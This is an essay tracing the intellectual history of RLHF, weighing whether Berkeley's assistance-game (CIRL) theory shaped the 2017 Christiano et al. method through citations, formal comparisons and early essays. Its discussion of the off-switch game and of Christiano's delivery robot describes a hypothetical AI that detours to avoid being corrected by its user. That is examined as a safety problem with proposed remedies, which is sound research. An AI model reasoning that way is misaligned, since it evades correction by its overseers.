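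In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as the Paris group's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. In both cases they listed what they had changed. When they defined their comparisons, they called their model "very similar" to that of Wilson and colleagues apart from the clips' starting states. They named the Wilson paper six times in the main text and the CIRL paper once.

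These credits are believable partly because a conference paper is supposed to be new, and crediting someone else with the basic approach makes it look less new. Two of the three reviewers did hold this against the paper. The researchers also had a selfish reason to give credit, because a reviewer who knew the older work would have objected if they had left it out. But they could have satisfied such a reviewer by just naming Akrour and Wilson in the long list.

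"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also cites earlier work for smaller parts of its method. It cites Daniel and colleagues' active reward learning for choosing questions by disagreement. It cites the Paris group and a 2016 workshop paper that Leike co-wrote for a better way of choosing questions, which it leaves to future work. Choosing questions was the only step that acted on uncertainty about the reward, so a reader would expect a citation to the Berkeley theory here if it had supplied part of the design.

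The simulated robots learned by *trust region policy optimization*, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley researcher who co-wrote the CIRL paper, was one of five people who wrote the 2015 paper on this algorithm. The reference list includes four other works he co-wrote, of which only the CIRL paper concerns assistance games. Trust region policy optimization can train an agent on any reward function, wherever that function comes from, so Abbeel's contribution here came from a different line of research.

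### Citations for the motive

In the introduction, the researchers connected the difficulty of writing reward functions with recent concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and cited three works:

- *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom;
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems whose six authors include Christiano and Amodei;
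- "Should we fear supersmart robots?" (2016), an article by Russell in *Scientific American*.

Russell's article and the CIRL paper both date from June 2016, so the researchers could just as easily have cited CIRL here. They did not, even in the July 2017 version, which cites CIRL two pages later.

Russell's public warnings therefore get some credit for the motive in this passage, but the theory of assistance games gets none. Russell's share of the credit is hard to judge. Christiano and Amodei had written about the problem in the same month as his article, so they can't have needed the article to discover it, although they may have heard his arguments earlier.

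The CIRL paper also cites *Superintelligence* on the long-term importance of giving machines the right values. Both groups may have taken part of their motive from Bostrom, in which case neither needed to persuade the other.

### When the CIRL passage appeared

The passage on CIRL is three sentences long and comes near the end of the paper's review of related work. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their work "could also be seen" as a specific instance of the CIRL framework, one in which the human can take part only by stating preferences. Even if this is mathematically right, "could also be seen" describes a way of looking at the finished work rather than how the researchers built their system, as "follows" does.

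The first version of the paper, from June 2017, did not include the passage. The researchers added it in the third version, dated 13 July, after the experiments were over. They may have read the CIRL paper long before, but if so, they either didn't think of it when they first described related work or didn't think it worth including.

In the same revision, they added the citation to Bradley and Terry and rewrote their passage on TAMER. It looks as if readers had pointed out gaps, though the authors might have noticed them on their own. The conference reviewers probably didn't ask for the CIRL passage, since none of their published reviews mentions it.

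The CIRL passage is absent again from the main text of the conference version. Christiano and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry citation from July, so they probably worked from a text that included the passage and removed it. Conference papers have a page limit, and the researchers also cut the comparison with Elo ratings, the calculation of costs and the discussion of COACH. They shortened the discussion of Akrour and Wilson but credited both in the same words as before. They may still have believed what the CIRL passage said, but they would probably not have cut it if it explained where their method came from.

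### Citations before and after 2017

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley did not cite the other tradition either. None of the 26 references in their CIRL paper is about learning from ratings or comparisons, and none is by Christiano. For related work, they discussed inverse reinforcement learning, the choice of good teaching examples, and the economics of how employers design incentives for workers. The cited work closest to the preference literature was the assistance model that Fern and Tadepalli helped develop.

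By 2018, at least some of the 2017 authors knew the Berkeley papers well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed extending the 2017 approach to tasks too complex for people to judge without help. Three of its six authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, had also worked on the 2017 paper.

| Work | Cites Berkeley theory for | Cites the 2017 paper for | Cites older work on ratings and preferences for |
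|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Inverse reinforcement learning, as the method to correct | Not yet published | Nothing |
| Christiano and colleagues, July 2017 | CIRL, as a framework that could include their work | – | The basic approach and the way of asking for feedback |
| Christiano and colleagues, conference version | No assistance games in the main text | – | The same two credits |
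| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | CIRL, as a formal statement of the problem and as an alternative; the Off-Switch Game, as an example of a safety problem; Inverse Reward Design, as a way for users to communicate what they want | Learning from comparisons with deep networks, and the failures that follow when feedback stops | Examples of the forms that feedback can take |

Leike and colleagues called CIRL "a formal model of reward modeling", but discussed it in a section on alternatives to their own plan. They objected that it leaves out important details, including that a CIRL algorithm can only be as good as its prior over reward functions. They accepted the CIRL paper's point that behaving efficiently is a poor way to teach. Like Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors, they used coffee as an example, writing that it is much easier to ask for coffee every morning at 8am than to make it at 8am several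 days in a row.

This is good evidence that three of the 2017 authors knew the CIRL paper well by late 2018. It doesn't show that they knew it well before June 2017, and citing it in July 2017 would have given them a reason to read it more closely.

In 2017, the researchers described their method as a possible instance of Berkeley's framework. That may be correct, but it isn't evidence that they got the method from Berkeley. In 2018, Leike and colleagues similarly wrote that inverse reinforcement learning could "be viewed as one approach to reward modeling", with recorded behaviour as the feedback. That may also be correct, but Russell had proposed inverse reinforcement learning twenty years earlier, so he obviously didn't get it from DeepMind.

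A citation to CIRL in one of OpenAI's later language model papers could show that the theory mattered at that stage, but not that it shaped the original experiments.

### The argument from citation to influence

A defender of the Berkeley account could argue as follows:

1. Christiano and his co-authors cited the CIRL paper.
2. They knew the CIRL paper while they were designing their method.
3. Knowing it changed the method, or helped them decide to work on it.
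4. The CIRL paper therefore influenced RLHF.

The first premise is true of the July 2017 version. The second premise is plausible but doesn't follow from the first, because the researchers added the citation after the experiments. Abbeel's affiliation with OpenAI in 2016 is better support for the second premise, because it made at least one CIRL author a colleague of the OpenAI researchers.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the citations barely support. The researchers credited other people for the basic approach, the form of the questions and the way of choosing them. To explain why the problem matters, they cited Russell's magazine article rather than the theory.

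The lack of a citation to CIRL in the first version doesn't show that the researchers didn't use it, either. That version also lacked the Bradley–Terry citation, although the researchers had already trained their reward models with that formula. They may have reached the formula by another route, such as the psychologist Duncan Luce's more general rule of choice, which they also cite, and learned its older name later. Either way, the first version gave an incomplete account of where the method's parts came from.

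The 2018 paper has a similar gap in its citations. Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent very uncertain about the reward could defer to a human or avoid risks. This is close to the central idea of the Off-Switch Game and to the cautious planning in Inverse Reward Design, both of which they cited elsewhere in the paper. Here they cited only work by Hendrycks and Gimpel, for inputs unlike the training data. They may have taken the idea from Berkeley without saying so, or regarded it as common knowledge by then.

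A missing citation is therefore better evidence against a borrowed procedure than against influence on the choice of problem. Researchers are expected to credit the procedures they use, and reviewers often complain when they don't. But few papers list all the conversations, talks and articles that made the problem seem worth working on, and nobody expects them to.

If a paper's first version leaves out CIRL, that is stronger evidence that CIRL didn't supply part of the method than that it didn't encourage the work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that authors would leave CIRL out of a first version 90% of the time if they hadn't used it at all, 60% of the time if they had taken only encouragement from it, and 10% of the time if they had taken part of their method from it. Someone who started at even odds between CIRL supplying part of the method and having no influence should drop to 10%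 on the method after seeing that the first version leaves it out. Someone who started at even odds between encouragement alone and no influence should drop only to 40% on encouragement.

We don't know the real percentages, but their order seems right. The missing citation is strong evidence against the claim that CIRL supplied the method, but only weak evidence against the claim that it encouraged the researchers to do the work. Citations are even less useful for judging whether the researchers would have run the same experiments in the same year without the theory. A warm acknowledgement in the first version would have shown that they valued the theory, but it wouldn't have settled that question.

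## Whether the 2017 method is an assistance game

Christiano and colleagues remarked only briefly on CIRL and said little about how it compares with their own method. The 2017 method meets the definition of a CIRL game, but only in a restricted form of the game, where the robot's uncertainty about the reward has little effect on what it does.

### Matching the parts

| Part of a CIRL game | Counterpart in the 2017 system | Fit |
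|---|---|---|
| States | The state of the simulator, plus the two clips on the screen | Fair: in CIRL both players see the whole state, but here the human sees only clips |
| Human's actions | Prefer clip 1, prefer clip 2, call a tie, or decline to judge | Good |
| Robot's actions | The agent's moves, and the choice of clips to show | Fair: separate processes make the two choices |
| Transition rule | The rules of the Atari game or the simulated physics | Good: the human's answers don't affect them |
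| Reward parameters, θ | The weights of a neural network | Good |
| Reward function | The network's output for each moment of behaviour | Good |
| Prior | A penalty on large weights | Loose |
| Discount factor | The one in the reinforcement learning algorithm | Good |

The definition allows θ to be anything that determines the reward function, so it can be all the weights of a neural network. The human doesn't know these weights, but she only has to answer as if some setting of them described what she wants.

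The prior is the weakest match. In CIRL, it describes what people are likely to want, and both players know it. The 2017 researchers penalised large weights in the reward model, which has much the same effect as a prior that favours small ones. But they set the strength of the penalty by how well the model predicted answers it hadn't trained on, so the penalty wasn't based on an assumption about what people want.

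In a CIRL game, the human's policy is part of the solution, not part of the game's definition. The 2017 system instead assumes that she compares clips according to the Bradley–Terry formula, except that 10% of her answers are random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a human who acts as if she were alone, and that many versions of it correspond to different fixed assumptions about her. The 2017 method is similar, with a fixed assumption about how she answers questions.

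The 2017 method also resembles an assistance game in the agent's goal, which Christiano and colleagues described informally as producing behaviour the human prefers "while making as few queries as possible". In a CIRL game, the reward can depend on the players' actions, so a designer could subtract a little reward for each question and let the robot decide when to ask. Christiano and colleagues instead fixed the number of questions in advance, on a schedule that roughly halved the rate of asking each time the length of training doubled.

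### The average over three reward models

The 2017 method most closely matches an assistance game in how its agent acts under uncertainty. A CIRL robot that will learn nothing more should maximise the average reward under its belief about θ, and the 2017 agent maximised the average output of three reward models. Each model was trained on a different sample of the comparisons, so the three could be seen as a very small sample from such a belief.

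Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the average θ. The reward computed from the average θ equals the average reward when the reward is a weighted sum with θ as the weights, as in their grid-world experiment. Averaging θ doesn't work for neural networks, because averaging the weights of three networks usually produces a network that resembles none of them. The networks' outputs have to be averaged instead, as the 2017 system did.

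The match is still approximate. The system rescaled each model's output before averaging, so a model that predicted large gains and losses counted no more than one that predicted small ones. An average over a genuine belief distribution would keep that difference. The theorem also applies only after learning has stopped, but the 2017 agent kept receiving feedback.

The researchers listed the average among several changes that had helped in early experiments. They did not derive it from a theory of uncertain rewards. Averaging models trained on different samples of the data was already a standard way to reduce errors in machine learning.

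### An act worth +10 or −8

The difference between the two approaches is easiest to see when the reward models disagree. Suppose an agent is considering an act, and it has two reward models that are equally likely to be right. After rescaling, one values the act at +10 and the other at −8. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent could also ask the human first, at a cost of 0.5, and she would answer correctly. Its options are worth:

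- acting at once: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1
- doing nothing: 0
- asking, and acting only if she approves: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 0.5 = 4.5

The averaging agent compares 1 with 0 and acts. An agent that solves the assistance game asks, and would do so as long as the penalty for asking was below 4. Even if 10% of answers were random, as "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes, she would be wrong only 5% of the time, and asking would be worth 4.05.

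Uncertainty doesn't always make the assistance-game agent more cautious. If the two models value the act at −10 and +8, the average is −1, so the averaging agent does nothing and gets 0. The assistance-game agent asks first. Half the time it learns that the act is worth 8 and goes ahead, so its expected value is 3.5.

The 2017 system could have resolved the disagreement, but only after the agent had performed the act. Suppose the act appeared in one clip and nothing happened in the other. One model would predict about a 95% chance that the person prefers the clip with the act, and the other about 5%. The system would very likely show her this pair, and her answer would correct the models. An unwanted act does almost no harm in an Atari game, so the researchers had little reason to make their agent ask first, though they would have had more with a robot that could break something.

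How close the system comes to an assistance game therefore depends partly on what counts as the robot. The agent alone never queries the human, but the robot does if it also includes the process that selects clips. That process chooses clips only by how much the reward predictors disagree about them, and does not estimate whether an answer would change what the agent does next.

### The missing teacher and the missing off switch

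A human in CIRL may give up some immediate reward to teach the robot. Contractors in the 2017 experiments usually answered in three to five seconds, and the method treated each answer as a noisy report of which clip was better.

The contractors who rewarded any progress towards passing a car in Enduro may have been teaching the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had predicted that experienced users would adapt their demonstrations to help a robot learn, and the contractors' behaviour looks similar, although they may simply have thought those clips were better. A CIRL robot could have treated their answers as hints about how to reach the goal, whereas the 2017 method treated them as evidence that getting close to a car was valuable in itself.

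Researchers who study assistance games still treat the human's strategy as part of the problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares an assistant's results with what the best pair of policies for the assistant and the human would have achieved. Christiano and colleagues compared their agent with one that could see the true reward, so their comparison doesn't show how much better the agent would have done if people had answered more strategically.

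The 2017 agent also has no reason to defer to anyone. It can't wait for approval, and the questions go out on the researchers' schedule whatever it does. If someone added an off switch to the simulation, the agent would treat it according to the average predicted reward. It would give no value to leaving the human free to press the switch, because it chooses actions without accounting for what it might learn from her decision.

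These omissions help explain why the 2017 researchers could call their method an instance of CIRL while Berkeley researchers present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advantage of assistance games to explicitly modelling the interaction between the user and an assistant that can't see their shared goal. The 2017 method can be described as an assistance game, but its agent doesn't reason about that interaction.

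### Feedback as a choice among options

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, worked out more exactly how comparisons relate to other kinds of feedback. They model feedback as a person's choice from a set of options, with better options more likely to be chosen. A *grounding function* translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score behaviour but not a sentence or the press of a button.

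In a comparison, the options are the two clips, and each stands for itself. With an off switch, the options are pressing it, which stands for the robot staying where it is for the rest of the task, and leaving it alone, which stands for the robot carrying on. Suppose carrying on is worth −2 to the human and stopping is worth 0. In the simplest version of their formula, she presses the switch 88% of the time, the same rate at which she would choose the better of two clips with those totals.

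Jeon and colleagues fitted nine kinds of feedback from earlier research into this model, including demonstrations, spoken instructions, physical corrections and the reward function a programmer writes. Some needed adjusting. People tend to punish a robot when it does worse than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues modelled punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the observed behaviour. They also had to change an earlier method that infers what people want from the state they have left a room in.

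A single model lets researchers combine different kinds of feedback and calculate which kind would be most informative next. In tests, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate. Ibarz, Leike and their co-authors had already chosen this order by hand for their 2018 Atari experiments.

This is a real connection between the 2017 method and Berkeley's research, but it covers only half of what an assistance game does. The model describes how a robot should interpret feedback, but not how it should behave while it is still unsure of the reward function. The 2017 method also simplifies how feedback is interpreted. In principle, a robot should update the probability of every possible reward function after each answer. Jeon and colleagues note that this is often too hard to compute, and they list the 2017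 paper among work that finds only the single best-fitting set of network weights.

Their survey also mentions a 2016 workshop paper by Holladay, Javdani, Dragan and Srinivasa, whose method used the same formula for comparisons and actively chose which questions to ask. So Dragan had worked on comparisons before the 2017 experiments, as well as that year. This would support the milder Berkeley account if the OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had used the workshop paper, but they don't cite it.

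### Reward learning as restricted assistance

The other unifying paper is *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues. Shah wrote it near the end of his time studying at CHAI, or afterward. He later said on the podcast TalkRL that the model of assistance was not new, and credited Fern and colleagues as well as CIRL. The paper was meant to explain why he preferred that model.

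Shah described two ways to build a system that helps people. A *reward learning* system has one module that learns what the human wants and another that acts on what the first has learned. An *assistance* system, such as a CIRL robot, does both in a single module, and asks questions when it expects the answers to help it increase the human's reward.

His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistance robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and then finish the pie. A reward learning robot can't form this plan, because its planning module can't choose to ask a question. If it has to act before Alice comes home, it can only guess which filling she wants.

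The paper's main formal result is that reward learning is equivalent to a *two-phase* form of assistance. First the robot asks its questions and the human answers them, and then the robot acts without learning anything more. The CIRL theorem about average reward describes the second phase.

The 2017 method fits this form fairly well if all of training counts as the first phase and the use of the finished agent counts as the second. It is then correct for the finished agent to maximise average reward. The method is closest to an assistance game in this case, but this is also where the optimal behaviour in an assistance game is least distinctive, because the robot has nothing more to learn in the second phase and so has no reason to ask or defer.

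Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, gives an example of a problem the restriction can cause. A robot can learn about people's preferences by looking at a room they have lived in. If it then optimises only the reward it infers, it will tend to leave the room as it is, because it assumes that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. Shah therefore had the robot treat its inference as a starting belief, which it could revise after interacting with the people.

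On TalkRL, Shah also distinguished how people train a system from what the system does once trained. His paper was mainly about the second, and he said that learning from human feedback could produce either kind of system. For instance, if judges consistently preferred clips in which a robot stops to ask about the filling, the robot would learn to ask. So the 2017 method can produce an agent that behaves like a good assistant, but only if the judges reward that behaviour, since nothing in the agent's objective makes it ask because it is unsure.

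### The exponential choice rule

Researchers in both traditions often use the same formula for human choices. If an option c has reward r(c), the probability that a person chooses it is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best one. If it is 0, she chooses at random. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5. When there are only two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

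In their grid-world experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied a version of this rule to whole paths through the grid, which they took from 2008 work on inverse reinforcement learning by Ziebart and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues applied the rule to pairs of clips, with β fixed at 1. They credited Bradley and Terry, Roger Shepard's 1957 research on how people generalise from one stimulus to another, and Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice. Jeon and colleagues cited Bradley, Terry and Luce, along with Robin Plackett's 1975 work on rankings.

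Jeon and colleagues also gave a new justification for the rule. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many patterns of choice are consistent with this, and the exponential rule is the most random of them, so it requires the fewest further assumptions about the person. A larger average shortfall means a lower β.

Both groups used a formula that is more than half a century older than CIRL, so their shared use of it can't show that either borrowed from the other. The formula also isn't part of the definition of an assistance game. The main result about the off switch, for example, assumes a human who chooses perfectly.

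### From instance to influence

Someone who wants to argue from the mapping to the Berkeley account needs roughly these steps:

1. The 2017 method is an instance of the CIRL framework.
2. An instance of a framework shares the framework's central ideas.
3. A later method that shares the central ideas of an earlier framework got them from that framework.
4. The CIRL framework therefore influenced the 2017 method.

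The first premise is true if the definition of an assistance game is read broadly enough to allow a human policy fixed in advance and a robot that cannot plan around future answers.

The second premise is false. A general definition usually covers some cases that lack the features that made it interesting. Solitaire meets most definitions of a game, for example, but someone who is good at it may know nothing about bluffing. The central ideas of CIRL are that a human has a reason to teach, and that a robot has a reason to learn and to take its uncertainty into account when it acts. In the 2017 method, the researchers decided in advance when people would answer and how the system would learn from them, so neither the people nor the system needed such a reason.

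The third premise has a different problem, which is that a lot of earlier work is also an instance of CIRL. Fern's model of assistance is one example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also fitted two other methods into the framework, Ramachandran and Amir's from 2007 and one by Cakmak and Lopes from 2012 for choosing what to teach a robot. None of these can have come from the CIRL paper, which was published in 2016.

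Even if the third premise only concerns later methods, as a defender could reply, the clip comparisons in Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's 2012 paper also fit the definition. There, θ is the expert's target policy, and the human's only actions are her answers. The 2017 researchers modelled their questions on that paper, so their method would resemble CIRL even if none of them had heard of it.

The older methods are arguably closer to CIRL than the 2017 one. Wilson and his co-authors kept a probability distribution over what the expert wanted, and Akrour's group in Paris chose demonstrations by the expected value of showing them. By 2017, three neural networks had replaced the distribution, and a simple measure of disagreement among them had replaced expected value. These changes mostly moved the method away from CIRL, whereas CIRL's influence should have brought it closer. This is not conclusive,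 because large networks made the older calculations much harder, and the 2017 researchers would have preferred to choose questions by expected value.

### The objective as something to learn

The claim of continuity is more convincing without the mathematics. On this version, Hadfield-Menell's group and Christiano's group both rejected the assumption that a designer should write down the objective and hand it to the machine. Both wanted the machine to learn the objective from people and expected it to keep learning while it worked. The CIRL paper ends by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Apart from "provably", this fairly describes what the 2017 researchers hoped their agent would do.

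This similarity may well be what people have in mind when they say that RLHF grew out of Berkeley theory. But Knox and Stone in Texas and Akrour's group in Paris had already built systems that learned their objective from a trainer's or expert's judgments, and kept collecting those judgments as the agent improved. The worry behind this approach is older still. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine, and they cite a 1975 article on organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another.

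Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning gives Berkeley an early claim to the idea, but that claim doesn't depend on the CIRL paper. Assistance games went further by giving the machine a permanent objective it can't see and making its remaining uncertainty about it affect what it does next. Fern and colleagues had part of this by 2014. Christiano and his co-authors left it out of their agent.

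## How the authors of the 2017 paper came to the idea

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, dates his first post on training AI systems with human judgments to 2015, a year before Russell's group published CIRL. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley when CIRL came out, so he is the most likely person to have brought the theory to OpenAI, if anyone did. But in his essays he considered a robot much like the one in an assistance game, and he put more hope in a different design.

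### Christiano's plan for cheaper feedback

In 2014, Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent*, which takes whichever action it expects its human overseer to rate most highly. Training such an agent requires many ratings, and people's time is expensive. He addressed this cost in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital.

Christiano's main example was a system that answers questions. Developers usually train one by collecting good human answers and having the system imitate them. Christiano thought this wasted information, because it treats every answer that differs from the human one as equally worthless. It also forces the system to answer as a person would, even where dull, mechanical wording would be clearest or where the system should admit that it doesn't know something any person would know. People can instead score the system's own answers, but those answers change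 as the system learns, so people have to keep scoring them.

Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the human ratings while using it to train the question-answering system. He wasn't sure whether the evaluator should give scores or compare answers. He noted that comparisons would still work as the system improved, while scores would need constant adjustment. He also wanted to save people's attention for the cases where their answers would be most informative.

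This outlines most of the 2017 design, and the example is closer to ChatGPT than to an Atari game. Christiano called the evaluator a very straightforward idea, but suspected that getting it to work well would be "both challenging and informative".

In the essay, he didn't mention inverse reinforcement learning, CIRL, or the work of Akrour, Wilson or Knox. He expected the research to continue existing work on active learning, in which a system chooses which examples to ask about. So he may have thought of the learned evaluator without help from the groups in Paris and Oregon, and found their papers later. In that case, when he and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as the Paris group's, they were partly describing a resemblance. This possibility slightly weakens the account that traces RLHF to academic research on preferences. The researchers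 are more likely to have borrowed the short clips directly, because he didn't mention clips in the essay and the researchers said they had closely followed Wilson's way of asking for feedback.

### What he took from inverse reinforcement learning

Christiano had thought about inverse reinforcement learning too. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he discussed a plan in which a machine observes a user, infers what the user wants and then tries to bring it about, "perhaps while working alongside the user and asking clarifying questions". He called this a particularly promising angle on AI safety because researchers could immediately build such systems for applications people already cared about, and deal with difficulties as they came up.

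Christiano's objection concerned human mistakes. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, researchers would still have to work out what she wants. The table might show that she eats a biscuit at eleven every night, but they couldn't tell from it whether she is enjoying a treat or failing to keep to a diet. A machine that predicts her perfectly can only do what she would have done. To do better, it needs a way to identify which of her actions are mistakes, and Christiano doubted that a model of human mistakes would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. The existing models mostly added some randomness to otherwise sensible choices. They were good enough for driving from one place to another, but he didn't expect them to work for designing a city.

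The same objection applies to assistance games, since a CIRL robot also needs a model of how the human chooses. It applies to the 2017 method as well, which assumed that one answer in ten was random, a model of human error no more sophisticated than those he had criticised. But the 2017 method depended less on its model. People judged behaviour they could see, and someone who can't do a backflip can still recognise one, so the system didn't have to infer a person's goals from her own imperfect attempts to reach them.

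Christiano also argued that machines might not need to learn very much about what people want. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also on Arbital, he described an ambitious system as one that learns a person's long-term preferences so well that it could keep pursuing them after her death. A narrow system would learn, for example, that she wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. He thought most people who worked on AI safety for its own sake had the ambitious kind in mind and had dismissed the narrow kind too quickly.

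He defended the narrow aim in largely the same way as he defended approval-directed agents. In the short term people want, among other things, to stay in control of their machines, and a machine that learned this could be very capable without taking control away from them. It could also keep asking questions as circumstances changed. The tasks in the 2017 paper are all narrow in this sense.

### The delivery robot

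Christiano came closest to discussing assistance games in an Arbital essay on inverse reinforcement learning and the value of information. In his example, a robot has to deliver an item and thinks there is a 60% chance the user wants it at home and a 40% chance he wants it at the office. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If he sees the robot going the wrong way, he will correct it.

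Suppose the robot adopts the reward function that best fits what it has seen so far. That function assigns 1 to a delivery to the home and 0 to a delivery to the office. If the robot avoids the restaurant, its expected reward is 1. If it goes past, there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, so its expected reward is 0.6. The robot would therefore take a detour to avoid being corrected, even if the detour reduced its reward by up to 0.4.

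Christiano knew of two remedies and thought both were viable. One was to make the user's real preferences the robot's permanent objective and have the robot treat them as an unknown fact about the world. The robot then expects a value of 0.6 if it avoids the user and 1 if it meets him, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.4 to be corrected. This is how a CIRL robot reasons. Christiano credited the idea to Daniel Dewey, who had written about agents that learn what to value, and did not mention Berkeley.

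The other remedy relied on the user's approval. If asked whether the robot should avoid him so that he can't correct it, the user would obviously say no. The robot can learn this the same way it learns what else he approves or disapproves of, without calculating the value of his answer.

Christiano found Dewey's remedy "much more intuitively attractive", but saw that it became complicated when a robot couldn't calculate the probabilities. The approval remedy seemed less principled but was easy to adapt to machines with limited memory and computing power. He wrote that he had become much more optimistic about controlling AI since he began to take the approval remedy seriously. The 2017 agent, too, would learn to seek correction only if its judges rewarded it for doing so.

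The copies of these essays on Arbital are undated, but Christiano wrote in one that he had not yet seen the problem "considered explicitly". The Off-Switch Game considers a very similar problem, so he probably wrote the essay before he heard about that research in June 2016. If so, he had already met the idea of acting on uncertainty about the reward, from a source outside Russell's group, and was putting more hope in approval. This is the evidence about Christiano that is hardest to reconcile with the claim that Berkeley's theory supplied his method.

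### From the essays to the experiments

*AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) describes the research Christiano was doing as a student with a $50,000 award from the Future of Life Institute. In his example, a phone alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. To find out whether that was a good decision, it sends a record of the decision to a human evaluator, who asks the owner and reports back. Christiano said researchers should pick out the decisions "where getting feedback would most reduce our uncertainty". A year later, the system he built with his colleagues chose clips for human feedback on roughly this principle.

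In the phone example, Christiano expected this method to fail if the phone understood the world better than its owner, because it might interrupt the owner for good reasons that the owner couldn't see. He proposed that people should then use other machines to help them evaluate the phone, and use each generation of machines to help supervise a more capable one.

He developed this into *iterated amplification*, which he explained in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. At first, the human is smarter than the AI and can train it directly. As the AI improves, the human uses several copies of it as assistants, and together they judge the AI's work. The hope is that this combination always remains more capable than the system it is training, even once that system surpasses any human.

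In 2023, Christiano wrote that he had worked on RLHF mainly to make such methods possible. These methods all depend on learning from expensive human feedback, and before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. They had no interest in how the approach might fail with very capable machines because they didn't expect anyone to get that far. He wanted to show that the basic version worked, so that people would start working on its deeper problems.

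Slides for a talk by Christiano (2017), *Scalable AI control*, help explain why he wanted to use deep networks. He aimed to produce safe versions of whatever AI systems worked, and to make them nearly as efficient as the originals, because otherwise developers would be tempted to skimp on safety. By 2017, the systems that worked used deep learning, so a method restricted to small problems was little use to him.

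He joined OpenAI full-time that year and thought the project would have a large impact. At first he considered using only synthetic feedback, to show that a system could learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing, and the paper uses both. Without Amodei's advice, the method might have been much the same, but the paper would have been a weaker demonstration of learning from people.

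Christiano's account is one man's memory of events six years earlier. He wrote it to defend the work against critics who thought it had done harm, so he had a reason to stress his safety motives. But the same motives already appear in the essays and the 2016 profile, so he can't have invented them afterwards.

His wider motive seems to be older than any of this. When 80,000 Hours asked what had led him to think AI alignment was so important, he said that he cared about doing the most good for the most people, and that most people will live in the future. He therefore looked for things happening now that could permanently change the future's direction, and one of them was handing decisions over to machines with the wrong aims. He named nobody in this answer, but people often forget who persuaded them of something, so this is only modest evidence that Russell didn't persuade him.

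### Leike's work on paying for rewards

Jan Leike started out in theory. In June 2016, he was at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, studying agents that act in environments they know almost nothing about. In the abstract of a talk that month, he said his focus was "not on practical algorithms" but on basic questions, such as how these agents should explore and when they count as optimal.

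Later that year, he wrote the workshop paper *Active Reinforcement Learning* with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier, and they posted it online in 2020. They started from the cost of having a person watch an agent and reward it. Ordinarily, an agent sees its reward after every action. In their version, every reward still counts toward the agent's score, but the agent loses points each time it chooses to see one.

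Suppose one action is known to be worth 5. Another is worth either 9 every time or 3 every time, with equal chances. An agent can find out which by taking the uncertain action once and looking at the result, but looking subtracts 4 from its total. With ten choices left, taking the uncertain action every time without looking is worth 60 on average. If the agent looks the first time, that choice is worth 2 on average after the subtraction. It can then take the better action for the remaining nine choices, which are worth 7 each on average. The total is 65, so it should look. With only two choices left, the average total is 9 with looking and 12 without, so it should not look.

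An agent like this decides whether a human judgment is worth asking for, as a robot in an assistance game would. So one of the 2017 paper's authors had recently worked on a problem close to the centre of Berkeley's theory. But the 2017 researchers cited this workshop paper only when discussing future work, and in their experiments people answered on a fixed schedule.

By June 2017, Leike was at DeepMind, where he and colleagues published a plan in 2018 to extend the 2017 approach to harder tasks. The plan opens with a list of eight earlier works that had defined the problem. They include a 2015 work by Russell and others, a 2017 piece by Christiano, several works by researchers in Berkeley who had no connection with Russell's group, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Leike and colleagues cited CIRL elsewhere but did not include it in this list.

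### Three weeks in Berkeley, 2016

Those other Berkeley researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI and isn't part of the university. In the early summer of 2016, MIRI and Leike's institute in Oxford ran three weeks of talks and workshops, to which MIRI invited people who worked on AI safety. More than 50 people came, about 15 on an average day, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016).

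MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* gives the schedule:

- **27 May.** Russell gave the opening talk, in which he discussed CIRL.
- **2 June.** Christiano spoke on "Training an aligned RL agent".
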